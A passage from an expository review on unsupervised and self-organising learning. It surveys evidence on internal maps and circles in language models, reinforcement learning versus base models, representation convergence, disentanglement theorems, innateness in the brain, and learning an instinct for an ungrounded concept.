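The probe is trained on real coordinates, so if the model recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could supply the geography by attaching the right coordinates to each country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For places in the left-out country, about 16% of all predictions fell closer to the true location than the place's own prediction did, compared with 7% when no country was left out and 50% for guessing. The probe put left-out countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geometry.

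Place names also carry information about location. Garg predicted coordinates using only short sequences of letters from the names, scoring 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Probes on Llama-2's activations closed 63% to 77% of the gap between those scores and a perfect one, so the evidence for these two maps still stands. For New York, the letters alone scored 0.33 and the probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes provide no good evidence of a map of the city.

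The evidence that the models use these maps is stronger for dates than for places. Gurnee and Tegmark found one unit whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model predicted different decades for when a work was written. For places, they only switched single units off, which harmed predictions most in passages about climate types and phrases such as "the highest mountain in Europe". They did not move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's statements about it changed to match.

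### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in the activations of language models without deciding in advance what to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations that each group could reproduce. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in one group's activations, and the months did the same in another's.

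They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the point for Monday to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation vector to its average. The models' answers shifted towards the answer for the new day, and in early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector.

GPT-2 has the circle but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, roughly what guessing would achieve. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of them, and 143 of 144 problems about months. Even a model that solves such problems may not calculate by moving around the circle. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model seems to use the circle to identify the month in the question, and its representation of numbers to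 do the calculation.

Engels and colleagues also thought the weekday circle might represent time continuously, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time of day did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

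Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation steadily around the circle. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes, but its experiments moved the activation in a late layer, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes. At the stage where the model represents the day, the code therefore behaves like seven separate states in cyclic order, more like seven SOM units joined in a loop than a continuous circle.

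### Where the circles come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circles to a simple pattern in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Let $C(d)$ measure how strongly months $d$ steps apart are associated. Simple word-embedding methods, which give each word a vector based on the words around it, learn the strongest patterns in the table of these associations. For a repeating cycle of 12 months, the patterns are waves, because

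$$\sum_j C(i-j)\,\cos\frac{2\pi n j}{12} = \lambda_n \cos\frac{2\pi n i}{12}$$

The table turns each wave into a multiple $\lambda_n$ of itself. When the association fades with distance, the multiple is largest for the slowest-varying wave, $n = 1$. The cosine and sine of this wave, $\cos(2\pi i/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/12)$, become the two main coordinates of month $i$, so the months lie on a circle. The same reasoning gives a curved line for years, which do not repeat, and explains why a linear probe can read the coordinates of cities. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this reasoning to musical chords and objects in the night sky.

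The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two of them. The use of many other words varies with the season, so December and January still appear near many of the same words.

Ritter and Kohonen's 1989 word map used the same kind of information, since it placed words by the average code of their neighbours. Simple word embeddings also lack a deep stack of layers, yet Karkada and colleagues found circles, timelines and decodable coordinates in them. These structures are therefore weak evidence that deep networks, or backpropagation through many layers, have special power. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is stronger evidence, because a disc's colour depends on the order of the moves and on every later capture, and so can't be read from a table of which moves tend to occur together.

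### Recognising images

Self-supervised networks have improved rapidly on ImageNet. SimCLR, a contrastive method from Google, reached 76.5% accuracy with a linear probe in 2020, about the same as a standard network trained on the labels. Meta's DINOv2 reached 86.5% in 2023, and DINOv3 reached 88.4% in 2025. SoftHebb's best result was 27.3%, but it used a much smaller network and far fewer images, so the learning rule accounts for only part of the difference.

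People still guide the learning indirectly. Meta's researchers chose how to alter the photographs and picked many of DINOv2's training images for their similarity to existing research collections, including ImageNet. But the linear probe adds very little computation, so the model must have learned nearly all of what separates the thousand classes during the unlabelled stage.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

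Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The strongest current models have gone through both stages, so their performance does not show how much the first stage contributed. Researchers therefore compare a model with its base model, the version from before the further training. They use "pass@k", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

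*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model had failed these problems when tested on its most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers at random according to its own probabilities, it was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely. A longer run of 2,000 steps did improve accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient scoring that largely set aside improvements in format.

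This pattern makes sense because if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score and training has no success to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a common family of methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also notes that pass@k for large $k$ sometimes falls after training, because the model concentrates on fewer kinds of solution. But the survey lists evidence on both sides, and the full title of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

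*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found a way past the limit. A teacher gave guidance on a small number of problems that were slightly too hard for the model. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could strengthen the new way of reasoning. Pass@256 improved more consistently than with reinforcement learning alone, but part of the new ability came from the teacher.

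Small models seem to learn most of their solutions to school mathematics problems by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then makes them produce those solutions reliably. That reliability matters a great deal in practice, because an answer that is right one time in four is of little use unless someone can check it. This estimate may not apply to the largest models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning on harder problems. Although the text used in the first stage is called unlabelled, it includes textbooks, worked solutions and answered questions that people wrote in order to teach, so this stage also involves some teaching.

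### Do different models learn the same thing?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one has learned from images and another from text. The proposed reason is that they converge on the same statistical model of the world. If so, the structure found by learning without labels would depend mainly on the world and much less on the designer's choices.

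One way to test this is to give two networks matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and count how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both. Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that large models can score higher on such measures by chance, especially if researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the best match. They corrected for this by pairing the items at random and measuring how high the scores then rose. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement about which items are neighbours still increased with model size after the correction, but the trend in overall similarity, which also depends on how far apart items are, largely disappeared.

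The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for picking the best match among many layers can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Networks can also agree for reasons other than a common model of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, so a shared design makes networks alike even before training. The trained models were alike mostly in how they process their input and much less in how they reach a decision. These figures measure overall similarity, so they do not undermine the agreement about neighbours. Training on similar text is another likely cause. If the circle of months follows from how often words appear together, any two models that learn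 from similar text should have it.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that similarity scores cannot show what they converge to, because the scores may partly reflect accidental correlations. It recommends studying what a representation does within the whole system, as the experiments on Othello-GPT did.

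### Would a strong learner find human concepts?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth began a related argument about concepts with an objection to his own view. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about the trees without singling out "tree" as a concept, so good prediction alone does not produce human concepts.

Real learners have limited capacity and cannot track every molecule, so they need summaries that keep what helps predict distant things and drop the rest. The exact position of a cell in a tree has almost no predictable effect far away, but we can infer a lot about other trees from knowing that the object is a tree. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions and expects many kinds of learner to find the same ones. He cited as evidence that image networks of various designs have units or directions in their activations for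 concepts such as trees.

Wentworth extended the argument to human values, which he considered a property of humans much as branching patterns are a property of trees. He thought there was about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form. But a system can represent values without acting on them. Wentworth put the chance that further training would use that representation at only 10% to 20%, and the chance of the whole approach working in the short term at about 10%.

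The later evidence fits the first part of the argument fairly well for simple, well-defined structures. Some models have simple codes for weekdays, locations and the state of a game board. Human values are much harder to test, because researchers have no agreed list of correct answers to train a probe on. A simple code could also be a by-product of word statistics, as with the months, in which case it would not show that the network had found the best summary for prediction.

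### Good predictions from a poor model

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, challenge the belief that representations improve as networks grow and perform better. They argue that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in disconnected pieces, for example by learning the two sides of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if a change meant for the mouth also distorts the eyes.

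Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each drew a single picture. Some had evolved as people chose the images they found interesting, and others had learned to draw the same pictures by backpropagation. Their internal organisation was very different. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, whereas in the trained ones it usually caused scattered distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests miss this difference because two networks can give the same outputs on all the usual data and still react differently when someone intervenes on them.

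Training a network to draw one picture does little to favour general rules, because the network never has to draw a second face. Large models have to predict billions of different texts, which should favour reusable parts, and Lee and colleagues' square and colour vectors are an example. The experiment therefore shows that a network can produce good outputs without being well organised, but it doesn't show how badly organised large models are.

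*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by comparing two versions of Othello-GPT. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should allow the same next moves after each of them. As Cao and colleagues describe the results, the version trained on random games passed this test, but the version trained on championship games did not. It would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

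The two versions had the same design and objective, so the difference must come from the data. The championship collection contained about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones, and strong players rarely reach the strange positions that random play does. The comparison does not separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of their variety. Either way, a network can learn to predict typical games well using a rough substitute for the board, and its errors appear only in atypical games.

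## How much must be built in before self-organisation can work?

The two versions of Othello-GPT differed because of their training data, but a self-organising map also depends on its designer's choices. Some of these choices determine which inputs the map treats as similar, and the map cannot learn them from data, however much it is given.

### What the designer fixes

The designer of a self-organising map determines which inputs count as similar before the map receives any data, by choosing the features, their scaling and the distance measure. The grid and the training schedule determine how the map arranges those similarities and which weak features it omits.

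Kohonen admitted that people often have to choose features by rules of thumb, and added that animals' feature detectors took a very long time to evolve. The distance measure also depends on the kind of data. For strings of symbols, such as genetic codes, he recommended counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, with weights based on how often each kind of error occurs.

Even with the features and the distance formula settled, the units of measurement can change the result. Take three people:

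- Ann is 1.60 m tall and weighs 60 kg.
- Bea is 1.90 m tall and weighs 61 kg.
- Cat is 1.61 m tall and weighs 64 kg.

| Scaling | Ann to Bea | Ann to Cat | Nearest to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and kilograms | 1.04 | 4.00 | Bea |
| Centimetres and kilograms | 30.02 | 4.12 | Cat |
| Each feature divided by its standard deviation | 2.24 | 2.35 | Bea |

When height is recorded in metres, a difference of 30 cm counts as 0.3, so weight matters more than height and a trained map would tend to put Ann next to Bea. When height is recorded in centimetres, the same difference counts as 30, so height matters more and the map would tend to put Ann next to Cat.

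Kohonen's remedy was to rescale every feature to the same variance or the same range, as in the last row, and he found that ordinary distance then worked for most practical studies. The units no longer matter, but a person's nearest neighbour now depends on who else is in the data. If a fourth person joins who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 100 kg, the spread in weight grows, weight differences count for less, and Cat becomes Ann's nearest neighbour again. Giving the features equal variance also treats them all as equally important, which is a poor assumption if some of them are mostly noise.

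### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that comparisons are useless if they count every possible feature equally. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because such a comparison makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose the world contains only a duckling and two swans, and every possible group of them counts as a property that its members share. Three animals can form eight groups, including the empty one. The two swans are together in two of these, the group of just the swans and the group of all three animals. The duckling and either swan are also together in two. With $n$ things, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ groups.

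The same happens with lists of yes-or-no features. In Ritter and Kohonen's table of 13 attributes, a horse differed from a cow in two and from a dove in ten. If the table also included every feature that can be built from those 13 using "and", "or" and "not", such as "has hooves or does not fly", any two animals with different entries would differ in exactly half of the features, so the horse would be no closer to the cow than to the dove.

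Similarity therefore requires some features to count more than others. The theorem does not specify where these weights come from. A designer can choose them, evolution can build them into sense organs, or a learner can derive them from a task by giving more weight to features that help to predict something useful. In the last case, somebody must still give the map the task.

### Can a learner find the real causes by itself?

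*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that without assumptions about both the learner and the data, no method can be relied on to learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled examples. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each independent factor that determines the data. For example, if pictures of a ball vary only in the ball's size and brightness, independently of each other, one number would follow size and another would follow brightness.

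Their proof constructs a different pair of factors that would produce exactly the same pictures, equally often. This is easiest to see when size and brightness are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, so turning the axes by 45° doesn't change its shape. Each new axis mixes size with brightness, yet the two new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curves.

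For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a bell curve, turns the cloud and converts back. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the new factors are

$$f(z) = \Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(z)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each value to the corresponding point on a bell curve, $A$ is the rotation and $\Phi$ converts back. With a turn of 45°, the pair (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0.24, 0.76), while (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is. Changing only the brightness from 0.50 to 0.84 has therefore changed both of the new numbers.

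A program given only pictures cannot identify the real pair, and a representation that separates one pair must mix up the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data do not help, because both pairs produce the same pictures however many are collected.

A SOM can still be useful here because rotating the cloud leaves all distances within it unchanged. The map can place similar balls together without identifying the causes, but its user has no reason to assume that one direction on the grid represents size and the other brightness.

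The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that favours the right answer. To test methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated factors. Adding the strength of each method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had worked on one set of images matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another set only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

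### What restores the answer

Changes over time can distinguish the real factors from the mixed ones. Suppose that size and brightness vary equally in the morning, but that in the afternoon the variance of size is four times that of brightness. The axes at 45° then have a correlation of 0.6, which rules them out as independent factors. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) turned this idea into a method in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They cut a recording into time windows and trained a network to tell which window each data point came from. If the sources' variances change from window to window in sufficiently different ways, the network's features contain the sources in a form that a standard linear method can separate.

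Several views of the same scene can also reveal its underlying factors. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues studied pairs of pictures in which some factors stay the same and others change, as in two nearby frames of a video. They proved that a learner can recover independent factors if it knows how many changed in each pair, even if it does not know which. In practice, their program estimated the number from the data. The altered copies used in self-supervised learning are also pairs of this kind.

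An intervention provides stronger information. If an experimenter holds the ball's size fixed while everything else varies, the learner can require one of its numbers to stay constant in those pictures. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that if pictures depend on the factors through a suitable polynomial, this number must be the size, apart from its zero point and scale. Each learned number is then a weighted sum of the true factors, so a number that stays constant while the other factors vary freely must give those factors zero weight. However, one intervention identifies one factor, and *Beyond identifiability* (2026) notes that most results of this type assume an intervention on every factor. A learner can intervene on some factors, as an infant does by turning a rattle, but not on others, such as the weather.

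Some researchers still hope that unlabelled pictures alone will be enough. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define a factor by two properties. A small change in one factor must alter the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes that other factors cause, and all combinations of the factors' values must be possible. For example, we could describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by length and width or by distance and direction from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition. The second condition favours length and width, because every length can occur with every width, whereas the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners.

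Under some further technical conditions, Simon and colleagues proved that these properties identify the factors even when the factors are correlated. Their experiments support the importance of right angles. When they removed a standard network's tendency towards right angles, its score for separating the factors of simple 3D scenes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The result is better read as the explicit statement Locatello and colleagues asked for of the assumptions that make unsupervised disentanglement possible, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that such disentanglement is impossible. The proof does not establish whether real-world concepts meet those assumptions.

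### Does the cortex start from scratch?

Neuroscientists have the same disagreement about what must be built in. Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered the columns of the touch cortex in the 1950s, later proposed that the whole neocortex, the large folded sheet of the mammalian brain, runs on one basic circuit. If he is right that cortical areas have much the same circuitry, if that circuitry carries out the same kind of learning everywhere, and if the areas still end up doing very different things, such as seeing and planning, then the differences must come mainly from what each area receives and learns.

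The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a strong version of this view in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, arguing that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, begin life without useful content. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this kind of learning system as producing little of use at birth and then finding increasingly abstract patterns. Byrnes does not claim that the brain is a blank slate, since he holds that evolution supplies the learning rules and that a separate "Steering Subsystem", which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies drives and reflexes. He is not sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream.

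One of his arguments concerns circuits that scramble their input. In the fruit fly, each cell in the mushroom body, a learning centre, receives signals from a largely random selection of smell channels, and the selection differs between flies. Genes cannot specify in advance what activity in a particular cell will mean, so whatever receives that cell's output has to learn it.

Critics can dispute each premise. Cortical areas share a plan but differ in layer thickness, cell types and long-range connections. Two areas with the same circuit could also start with different connection strengths. Genes largely determine which signals reach each area. The ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process vision show that input matters a great deal, but they show this only for two sensory areas with similar circuits.

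In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from evolved wiring and that learning mainly adds to it. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Animals this young have had too little experience to learn such skills, so their genes must have produced circuits that already work.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point about machines in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought DeepMind overstated its case when it presented its game-playing programs as reaching superhuman skill from a blank slate. AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of each game and a ready-made procedure for searching through possible moves. Marcus wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to innate structure.

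Byrnes's picture offers a good reply to the example of the colt, because walking and hunting could depend on the brainstem and spinal cord while the cortex still learns from scratch. Another reply is that some learning starts before birth, such as the learning driven by retinal waves. AlphaZero's built-in search is general enough to work for chess, shogi and Go, which makes it very different from built-in knowledge of good chess positions.

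Both sides can also cite the size of the human genome, which holds roughly 0.8 gigabytes of information. A list of every connection in the cortex would take about half a million times as much. Supporters of learning can conclude that the content of the cortex must come from experience. Zador concluded that the genome acts as a bottleneck, so the wiring rules that evolve must be short and still produce useful circuits.

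Byrnes accepts innate drives and learning rules, and Zador accepts learning, so the two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. They disagree about whether genes give the cortex specific knowledge, such as what a face looks like, or only the means to acquire it.

### Learning from one child's view

If a generic learner could acquire such knowledge from one child's experience, we would have less reason to think that genes must supply it. Researchers can test this with SAYCam, a data set of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly six months and two and a half years.

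In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained networks to tell which stretch of the recordings a frame came from, which is essentially Hyvärinen and Morioka's method. A linear probe could recognise many everyday objects from the resulting features. In 2024, Orhan and Lake trained newer networks on 200 hours of video from one child. The best ones achieved, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on the other two children's recordings gave very similar results.

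Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and transcripts of the accompanying speech. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results show that a good deal of visual knowledge can be learned from a child's surroundings without built-in knowledge of objects. They came from only 200 hours of video, about 2% of a child's waking time over two years. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Orhan estimated in 2023 that a much larger network would need about 20,000 hours of such video, at higher resolution, to recognise ImageNet's objects about as well as people do. Bria Long and colleagues collected a larger set of children's recordings, called BabyView, and reported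 in 2024 that performance improved with more video but remained below that of networks trained on curated images.

The recordings also reflect innate structure. A child turns towards faces and moving things, and adults hold up objects and name them, so the video favours what people find worth looking at. The networks also learned by backpropagation. The experiments weaken the argument that knowledge of objects must be innate, but they do not show that a child's brain learns it in the same way.

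### Attaching an instinct to a learned concept

If the cortex learns from scratch, instincts about complex things are hard to explain. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beaver, raised indoors by people since infancy, that built a "dam" from household items without being taught. Its genes could not have contained a picture of those items. If each brain develops its own code for "things that can be stacked", the genes also could not have specified which cells to connect to the urge to build. The ungrounded alignment problem is how to build in a response to a specific concept without knowing what form the input will take.

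Pickett and colleagues tested a small version of it. A network received about two million images of handwritten letters, in the order the letters occur in English Wikipedia. The program shuffled the pixels the same way in every image, so the network could not rely on prior knowledge about pictures. The network received no labels. Its task was to respond to the word "fnord", which hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

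The only knowledge built in was a table of how often each letter follows each other letter. After a "t", for example, the next letter is "h" about 14% of the time. For image $i$, the network gives a probability $e_{i,x}$ that it shows letter $x$. The table $B$ turns this into a prediction for the next image:

$$d_{i+1,y} = \sum_x B(y \mid x)\,e_{i,x}$$

Training makes these predictions agree with what the network infers from the next image. It also requires each prediction to fit its own image better than it fits the other images, which prevents the network from giving the same answer every time.

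The best network named 82.1% of new letters correctly, compared with 82.3% for an identical network trained with labels and 3.8% for guessing. In a test where half the words were "fnord", it gave the right response 99.9% of the time. When photographs of 26 kinds of object replaced the letters, it recognised only about 24% of them, compared with 33% for the network trained with labels, but it still detected "fnord" with 85% accuracy.

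Similarity alone was not enough to identify the letters. K-means, which is a SOM without neighbours, put only 29% of the letter images in the right group, even with the best possible matching of groups to letters. Some images of "a" look more like an "o" than two ways of writing "z" look like each other. Letter frequencies did not help much either, because "l" and "h" are almost equally common. Networks given only the frequencies named about 4% of letters correctly. The order of the letters resolved the ambiguity, much as changes over time separate hidden factors.

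The 676 built-in numbers were enough to give meaning to a network with just over 50,000 learned weights. But the conditions were favourable. The table came from the same source as the text, and Pickett and colleagues gave the network the number of letters and the word's frequency in the test. Most training runs got stuck in poor solutions, so they ran 64 and kept the one with the lowest training error, a measure that requires no labels.

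The method would be hard to extend to an animal's concepts. Pickett and colleagues point out that a similar table for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries. Even at one byte per entry, that is more information than the human genome can hold. If evolution solved the beaver's problem in a similar way, the beaver's genome must encode a far more compact description of how things in the world go together.
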